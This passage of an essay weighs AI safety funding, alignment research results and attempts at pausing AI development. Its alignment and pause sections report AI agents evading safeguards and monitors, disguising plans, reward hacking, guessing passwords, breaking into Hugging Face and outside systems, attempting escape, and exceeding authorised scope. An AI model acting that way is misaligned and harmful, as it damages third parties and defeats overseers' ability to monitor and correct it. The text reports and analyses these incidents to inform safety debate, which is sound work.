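The evaluators had a large influence on MIRI's grant. Soares and Bourgon, who run MIRI, were evaluators in the fund's Main Track, but that track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. The rest came from the Freedom Track, which is for work that protects individual liberty and self-government. That track recommended $14 million in total, although the fund had expected $2–4 million. Without this unplanned increase, the 2025 record would probably show much less support for a halt.

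### Do the grants match the list?

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna also provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. The amounts the fund lists for its 2026 round total about $63 million, with $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. That total is less than half the size of Resolution's single grant.

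Most grants in both rounds are for "general support", so the best available check is to compare Tallinn's restrictive priorities with what the grantees do.

| Restrictive priority | Closest grants in 2025 | Closest grants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits and off-switches | AI Futures Project, $2.0 million; MIRI, $1.6 million | PauseAI Global, $1.5 million; AI Futures Project, $1.3 million |
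| Data-centre certification | Ulyssean, $0.2 million | TamperSec, $0.6 million; Ulyssean, $0.3 million |
| Liability laws | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, $0.15 million; Legal Safety Lab, $0.1 million | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, $1.0 million; Legal Safety Lab, $0.8 million |
| Labelling and veto committees | No clear match | No clear match |

TamperSec and Ulyssean match data-centre certification indirectly. They develop security and verification tools, which could help inspectors check what a data centre is doing but could also protect a company's models from theft. Their work fits the hardware controls on the constructive half of Tallinn's list equally well. The two legal groups may do much more than work on liability.

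Grants to groups that clearly seek limits fell from $3.6 million in 2025 to $2.8 million in 2026, even though the total nearly doubled. MIRI was no longer listed, except as the charity that receives money for two other projects. PauseAI appeared for the first time, with $1.5 million for its global organisation and $38,000 for its German branch. Tallinn provided most of the $2.8 million, which was about 7 per cent of his money in the round and less than 2 per cent of Moskovitz's.

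Moskovitz's largest grant was $3.0 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Two life-extension groups, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death, received $2.1 million between them, more than the two PauseAI organisations did.

Some of the grants go to groups that want the measures on Tallinn's list, but those groups receive a small share of the money. One explanation is that the list no longer describes his priorities well. In an online discussion in 2025, a critic complained that the list's restrictive proposals were complicated and easy for companies to evade, and suggested funding local coalitions that oppose new data centres. Tallinn replied that the page with the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

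His giving also extends well beyond AI. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* added three rounds of $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with decisions due by the end of November. The self-enhancement round resembles his constructive aim of strengthening human intelligence. The new rounds will also make the share of his giving that supports limits look smaller, without necessarily reducing the amount.

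### Other funders

Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. The outside digest projects about $350 million for 2026 by simply doubling Longview's growth in the first half of the year. These totals show how quickly Longview's donors are increasing their giving, but they aren't divided between research and policy.

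The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, according to the digest. It has since announced $130 million in grants and plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The digest's author guesses that about $250 million of the 2026 total will go to AI safety. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Slowing or capping AI development is not among its stated areas.

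Founders Pledge publishes much more detail about much smaller sums. In Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), it describes five grants worth about $1.2 million. Two-thirds of the money went to testing AI systems:

- $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, for tests of whether models manipulate people. The EU AI Office needed these before it gained enforcement powers, due in August 2026.
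- $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, for a public dashboard that makes test results comparable.

The rest paid for coordination and political work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and communications to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. Future Matters, based in Berlin, received about $300,000 to coordinate around 130 organisations.

These grants are hard to place on either side. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade a user to endorse mass violence, although it refused a direct request for the same material. Founders Pledge reports that Google then reduced this behaviour by more than 50 percentage points. The test improved a model, as alignment research is meant to do, and a regulator could use a similar test to enforce a rule. Counting all such grants as alignment research, or all as policy, could greatly change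 a small funder's apparent priorities.

A list of grants also leaves out what an organisation spends from its own budget on campaigns in its own name. One example is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded. According to Campos and Schiff, Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, when private money for AI safety was scarce. It later published the 2023 pause letter, which probably did more to publicise limits on AI capabilities than many grants have.

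Adding up the funders' totals would also count some money twice, because Coefficient Giving sometimes funds organisations that make their own grants.

### How AI funding differs from other causes

Campos and Schiff compare the funding of work on extreme AI risks with that of the climate and animal welfare movements. Those movements presented their causes early on as social problems that people could help solve by protesting or changing what they bought. People worried about AI mostly presented the risks as a technical problem for researchers, which left the public with little to do and gave donors more reason to fund research than mass campaigns.

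Their explanation best fits the period before ChatGPT. They report that funders, including Open Philanthropy, later shifted much of their attention to policy. Even then, the movement for a pause remained very small, and most of its participants were experts. It is therefore weak partly because of earlier funding choices, and a donor who refused to support it because it was weak would be deferring too much to those choices.

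The other movements also suggest that a successful campaign need not be expensive. Campos and Schiff describe how Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with few resources, won changes from large companies such as Revlon and McDonald's by threatening them with damaging advertisements and demonstrations while continuing to talk to their employees. A funder could spend very little on this kind of campaign and still consider it important. But Spira's tactics may not work as well against AI companies, because he asked firms to change some of their practices, while a halt would require AI companies to give up what they regard as their future.

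Radical campaigners can make moderate ones seem reasonable to negotiate with, which researchers call the *radical flank effect*. The evidence is mixed, because radicals can also discredit a whole cause. A grant to PauseAI could therefore strengthen or weaken a group that lobbies for modest safety rules, and grant records would not show either effect.

AI funders are trying to prevent an event that may never happen, and nobody will be able to say which grant prevented it. Climate and environmental funders can at least measure carbon emissions or water quality. Campos and Schiff argue that AI funders have to rely on indirect signs of success, which depend on what each funder already believes about AI. So a funder's growing support for alignment research is evidence of its confidence in that research, but only weak evidence that the research is working.

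AI safety depends on a few rich donors, and it lost one when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in scandal in 2022. A wider base of small donors would make its funding more secure. It might also change which work gets funded, because small donors don't have to agree with the same few grant-makers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges are meant partly to attract such donors.

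### Money that grant lists miss

The largest omission from public grant lists is probably the safety work that AI companies pay for themselves. A company that spent $20 billion a year on compute and used 1 per cent of it for safety research would be spending $200 million, more than Resolution's grant. If the lists included this work, the field's recorded spending would lean further towards technical work.

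Published grant records also leave out some political money. Because the law limits lobbying by charities, some groups set up separate organisations for it. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has an Action Fund, for which Tallinn's evaluators recommended $772,000 in 2025, compared with $289,000 for the charity itself. Other donors give directly to campaigns and candidates, as Anthropic did with its $20 million for Public First, and foundations' grant lists do not include those gifts. Some funders also keep politically sensitive grants private. Published records may therefore understate work on laws more than they understate research.

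A low total can also mean that funders found too few groups to support. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps* reports that comparatively few teams can turn technical safety ideas into enforceable standards or take a message to both US parties, and expects that legislation may be late, weak or shaped by industry as a result. This agrees with the earlier rough estimate that such implementation work gets less than 10 per cent as much money as safety research.

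But a shortage of good applicants can't be the whole explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, which the fund hoped other donors would take up. Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. A former member of its policy team estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time, and recalled that promising proposals waited too long or failed because nobody had time to assess them. One large research grant takes less staff time per dollar than forty small policy grants, so a busy funder has a reason to prefer research even if it values both equally.

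Outsiders can't easily tell whether funders turned down campaigns for limits on AI capabilities or never heard from any, because funders rarely publish rejected applications. Outsiders also can't see whether a project already has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000, as *We're Building grantmaking.ai* points out.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Several donors who fund AI safety also own stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried all invested early in Anthropic. In the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a critic argued that the company would have been harder to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz. The critic also worried that such an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticise the company later.

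Tallinn said his policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute do much the same. One of his reasons was that he donates more when he is richer, so a stake in AI companies would provide the most money when AI is advancing fastest, which may be when safety work needs it most. Tallinn has also said that he keeps his investments small to avoid speeding the companies up. He admitted that he had hesitated because investing signals approval, but he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused. The critic accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere.

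Campos and Schiff report a similar dispute about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped OpenAI accelerate AI progress. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over the company's approach to safety. These defences are in tension, because a company that can easily replace a donor has little reason to listen to it. Both can be true only if OpenAI wanted something besides money from Open Philanthropy, such as its reputation among safety researchers.

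Donors with stakes in AI companies have a financial reason to prefer alignment research to a halt in AI development. Campos and Schiff warn that close ties to the industry may stop funders from supporting work that company leaders would find too hostile. The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest, since much of its wealth depends on OpenAI, which a limit on capabilities would restrict.

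The grants to PauseAI show that donors with a stake in an AI company may still support limits. Tallinn gave its global organisation about $1 million in 2026 and Moskovitz gave it $480,000, although both had invested in Anthropic. But those sums are tiny compared with the research grants, and the conflict of interest is only one possible reason for the gap. A donor with no shares might make the same choices because they expect alignment research to succeed or a campaign for a pause to fail. Separating these motives would require comparing donors who hold similar views about AI but different investments, and there are too few large donors for a reliable comparison.

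## What results in alignment research show so far

Much of the dispute over priorities depends on whether alignment research can keep up with capabilities, which is harder than making some progress. Most of the relevant results from 2026 come from AI companies, which have the best access to frontier models but also a commercial interest in showing they can control these models.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

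Alignment researchers are scarce, so the field would have a better chance of keeping up if AI systems could do much of the work. In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether models that already help to build their successors could also speed up alignment research. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test, run as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

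They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), leaking private information, and *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits the way it is scored instead of doing the task. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time. A separate program scored each attempt, and the agents used the scores to plan the next one, continuing for up to 48 hours.

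A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, if training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 91 per cent, the method would have closed 85 per cent of the gap. The agents usually had to improve results on three to five tests at once, without seeing the questions, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved results on every test.

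Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on another test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The best automated method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 in model fees, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

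However, the comparison favoured the agents. They could test and revise their methods about 150 times, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and passed a check for damage to its other abilities. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether we compare average or best results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the humans 20 per cent, but the best automated method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

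A smaller experiment came closer to real product development. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, so the 65 per cent may overstate its progress.

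The methods may have had side effects too. In the main experiment, the small models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods still passed the check on other abilities, but that check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents' success with these failures may not carry over to unknown ones, because the agents need a test score to measure their progress. No test exists for failures that nobody has noticed, or that seemed too minor in weaker models to measure. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from training against a single test did not generalise, so even a known failure needs several good tests. Some serious failures may appear only when a model works for days, and agents could make far fewer attempts at fixing those than they can with 30-minute experiments. The study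 also did not check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

People who put alignment first can still find the study very encouraging, because AI agents can now do part of the research for about $4 an hour each. Humans could look for new failures and write tests, and leave agents to find the fixes. People who put limits first can answer that the study covered the easiest part of the problem, and that automation also helps capability research. Chen and colleagues themselves think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. The study makes it likely that known failures will become cheap to reduce, but the dispute is mostly about failures that are not yet known.

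### Anthropic's own risk ratings

AI companies publish a *system card* with each major model, describing the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned models as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rated it as "low", a higher risk.

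Anthropic had already raised its estimate in August, so Opus 5.5 did not cause the change. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it raised the estimate because it had become less certain after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

The July rating rested largely on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated "very low". Opus 5 was no more capable overall and did not seem to behave worse. When Anthropic monitored the use of Opus 5 inside the company, it found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses, and all of them seemed aimed at finishing the user's task. In one case, an early version that had accidentally been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term deception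 in this monitoring.

The August rating rests on a longer argument, set out in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). These are its main claims:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm.
3. It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that nobody has noticed.
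4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations will probably do little harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from general misalignment that nobody has noticed.

A lot depends on the third claim, because if it is wrong, the sixth offers only modest protection. Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It also lists several ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests and behave better in them, or their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

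METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October, and its reviewers included Beth Barnes, who ran the debate experiments at OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight, since the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi sums up that the reviewers doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low.

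The rating got worse even though the test scores improved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results so far on the company's automated alignment audit. The rating and the scores can move in opposite directions because the audit measures behaviour in simulated situations, while the rating also depends on how far Anthropic trusts its tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is sceptical of such scores in general because she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has made models better aligned or has taught them to game the benchmarks.

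People who put alignment first can point out that Anthropic still rated the risk "low" after a bad summer, that the newest model behaved better, and that Anthropic revised its rating when the evidence changed. Those who put limits first can point out that real incidents prompted the revision, rather than the tests meant to give early warning. Before the revision, Zvi made their argument in *Claude Opus 4.8*, writing that the risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, though both are improving. The change from "very low" to "low" fits that view, but the ratings are too vague to show how quickly the risk is rising. They also cover only today's models, so the risk from superintelligence could be high even if "low" is correct.

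### Whether developers can still read a model's reasoning

Several of these checks depend on what models write while they reason. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the agents' reasoning and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. None of the methods they reported came from those 39. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that approved their code, and wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so.

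Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not do so. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, became harder to monitor.

The explanation could be harmless, since a model that finds a task easy may write less about it and give a monitor less to read. But Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models trained not to cheat sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which could include hiding their plans. Under either explanation, a low count of detected misbehaviour is less reassuring, which weakens one of the main supports for risk ratings.

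David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's system card for Astra, resigned in October and wrote that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi interprets the card itself as a sign that things are badly wrong. But he notes that Robinson is not very worried about existential risk, so the resignation is better evidence about how careful OpenAI is than about the chance of an AI takeover.

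People who put alignment first see the Astra finding as a research problem that developers noticed while they could still read much of the reasoning. Developers can now study which kinds of training keep it readable. People who put limits first ask whether companies would use that training, since it may cost more and a company in a race has a reason to choose a cheaper kind. Both can be right, because researchers have to find the safer method and companies have to be willing to pay for it.

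### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

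The episode looks more like reward hacking than a bid for power. But Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and spoke for himself, thinks it developed in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences he names are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He wants AI development to slow down now, and thinks building AI as fast as possible would carry roughly a 50 per cent risk of takeover.

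Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives a more sceptical reading. Its two authors, who claim no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But they accept that the agents communicated secretly, broke instructions and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. The question of volition therefore matters less than it may seem, because a company needs to know whether its agents will do such things again, and it can study that without settling what they want.

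Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, six days after it published the "very low" rating for Opus 5. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models' reasoning was biased towards what they already believed, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

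Anthropic then tested one possible cause by deliberately training a model on 80 of its real training tasks that allowed or had produced reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and change its own reward, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved comparably. This is good evidence that a lot of reward hacking in training can make a model dangerous in other ways, though Anthropic does not claim that reward hacking is the only cause. An earlier review had found reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults in more than a tenth of the training environments the company was using.

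In a later assessment, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of its incidents. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time and suggested that better training environments had caused the decrease. It also admitted that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests modelled on the incidents, including one with no legitimate solution.

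A supporter of alignment research can say the field worked as it should here, because people found a failure, reproduced a likely cause in an experiment and changed the training. A supporter of limits can reply that the failures reached other people's computers before this happened. OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI paused some training afterwards and later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it evidently wanted more time as well. Learning from accidents is reasonable only if people can survive them. The same concern comes up in Reed's interview with Irving: developers can repeat a failed capability experiment, but they may be unable to undo a serious enough alignment failure.

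### Why the same results support both orders

Most of these results concern failures that people have found, and the two sides disagree about how much of the danger comes from those failures. Two people can therefore accept every number in the August study and still disagree about how much it helped. For example, research that removed 85 per cent of the risk from known failures would lower the total risk by about three-quarters if those failures accounted for 90 per cent of it, but by only 17 per cent if they accounted for 20 per cent.

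Strategists may also disagree about whether it is reassuring that models usually behave well. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90 per cent confident that today's models do roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If so, he thinks this will probably remain true of early superintelligences. He still puts the existential risk from misalignment above 10 per cent because of the rare exceptions. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the same discussion, saying that most of the danger comes from AI systems that consistently have large unintended goals, and that rare failures matter mainly because they make such systems more likely.

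If RohanS is right, an average score is a poor measure of the risk, and developers should look for the worst thing a model does in millions of attempts. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01 per cent could still allow almost 1,000 incidents in ten million responses. A good average is more informative if Cotton-Barratt is right, provided that models don't behave well only because they recognise a test.

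### What a measurement of safety productivity would need

Better evidence would have to show how much a given amount of research reduces danger, a relationship Gan had to assume in his models. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Researchers could still measure part of the relationship between research and danger with an experiment.

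One team would train hidden faults into copies of a model, including faults that appear only in rare situations or after days of work. A second team would try to find and remove the faults without knowing what they were. The organisers would decide at random how much time and compute the second team got for each copy. If that team removed 30 of 100 faults in one month and 51 in two, each month would have removed 30 per cent of the faults present at its start.

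The organisers would then have to repeat the experiment on stronger models with the same budget. If a month's work still removed 30 per cent of the faults, alignment research would be keeping up with capabilities. If the share fell to 10 per cent, it would be falling behind, even if the total number of repairs kept rising because companies spent more. The organisers would also need to keep training the repaired models to see whether the faults came back, and to measure whether the repairs made the models more capable.

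Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so researchers would need to check the experiment against real events. They could count the serious failures that emerge after a model's release and calculate what share the earlier tests had predicted. Anthropic's incidents would count as misses. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the faults would still require judgement, and no experiment on current models can include a fault that only a superintelligence could have.

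Outsiders would need access to models during training and the right to publish an unwelcome result to run such an experiment. METR had neither for its October review. It based the review on a single document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.

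## What happened when limits were tried

METR could review Anthropic's report only because Anthropic agreed, and most limits on AI development so far have also depended on the companies' consent. A company can end its own pause whenever it likes, but a binding limit is harder to escape because a government or another outside body can punish violations. Laws that require only audits or reports don't limit development.

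Several groups have tried to slow AI development since 2023. Limits may still be possible despite their failures, because an attempt can fail through bad timing or one politician's veto. A company's pause doesn't prove that limits are feasible, since the company may have had to stop anyway to repair its security.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

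Only a few companies could train such a system, and none of them announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the signatories wanted for its own reasons, though outsiders could not check.

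The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not lead governments to impose a moratorium. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report very large training runs. The reporting requirement did not slow the companies down, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to Biden's order, because ChatGPT had already put AI on the political agenda.

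The episode is good evidence that a public appeal alone won't make competing companies stop. It is weaker evidence about whether a negotiated pause would work. In 2023 nobody had a system for checking compliance, so each company could reasonably expect the others to carry on.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that the idea came too early. He writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the signatories wanted companies and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. That work did not require dangerous models, and OpenAI was still asking for common standards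 in late 2026.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, came much closer to a binding limit. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The only rule that could have stopped a company that met these requirements was a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

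The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, after Wiener softened it, partly in response to Anthropic's suggestions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom's later conduct suggests that SB 1047's size-based thresholds were not his only objection to the bill. In 2025 he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which also uses such thresholds. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not let the state block a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, as had several California Democrats in Congress, so lobbying and concern for the state's economy may explain the veto at least as well as Newsom's stated reason.

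The two bills suggest that reporting duties are easier to enact than limits, though this evidence comes from only one governor's decisions. SB 1047 also shows that legislators will sometimes vote for a conditional limit even when most of the industry objects.

A reporting law may also have less effect than its supporters hope. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company will give the government one document and use another for its real decisions.

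### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known conditional commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and the company promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind. The promise depended on Anthropic alone, and the company could change it without anyone else's agreement.

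Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

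An old objection to a pause is that a less careful rival will win the race. It may be correct, but a company trying to protect its revenue would say the same thing. The two motives are hard to separate because a company that paused would lose revenue to the same rivals that would make its pause useless.

The commitment never led to a pause, so it didn't test whether pausing would work. In May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, it added them and released the model. The rewritten policy drops the promise to stop and relies more on regular risk reports, including the one that METR later reviewed.

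### The employees' letter and the summer pauses

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted the US government's help with tools for slowing AI development. The government could have funded ways to verify a slowdown or given competitors legal permission to agree on one. By the end of September it had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and sponsored a voluntary accord with the companies, neither of which slows development.

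The letter had a more visible effect on how company leaders talk. Amodei linked to it in his September essay and took his title from it. But senior executives had also signed it, so it may have reflected a change in their views as much as it caused one.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month. OpenAI immediately stopped some internal use of its frontier models, including runs in which the models could execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused part of its *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that other research and work on customer products continued.

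OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also had incidents, and reported in August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In November it went further and delayed *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

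| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Stated use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Securing and testing research environments, more monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Finding and closing escape routes |
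| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Improving security and alignment |

These pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly. But the first three followed security failures. A company whose agents have just attacked outsiders has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

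OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of alignment tests affecting what a company does. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Commercial caution could also explain the decision, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop the company from using it to develop the next one.

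### Amodei's case for delay

Amodei published his September essay between OpenAI's two pauses. He had become convinced that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

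In the essay, the main reason to delay capabilities is to allow time for alignment research. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the other work he has in mind, including interpretability, testing, and more careful operations at the companies.

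His reasoning about when to slow down closely resembles the case for a late pause. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and he thinks researchers could not have learned the same lessons from earlier models. But he wants development to continue more slowly, with enough time to align and safeguard each model.

If a year of alignment work achieves little, Amodei's main argument for the year weakens. His second reason, that society needs time for public debate about how to use AI, would still hold. Supporters of a halt can add that diplomats need time to negotiate.

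Under his plan, frontier companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators could check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, though they don't slow anything themselves. The second step needs government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law, for example, generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

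### How rivals and governments replied

Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

These replies committed the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Another Outlook India article, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, notes that neither he nor Altman fully endorsed the plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for caution might attract some investors, so support for pacing in general terms is weak evidence that a company would accept a costly limit.

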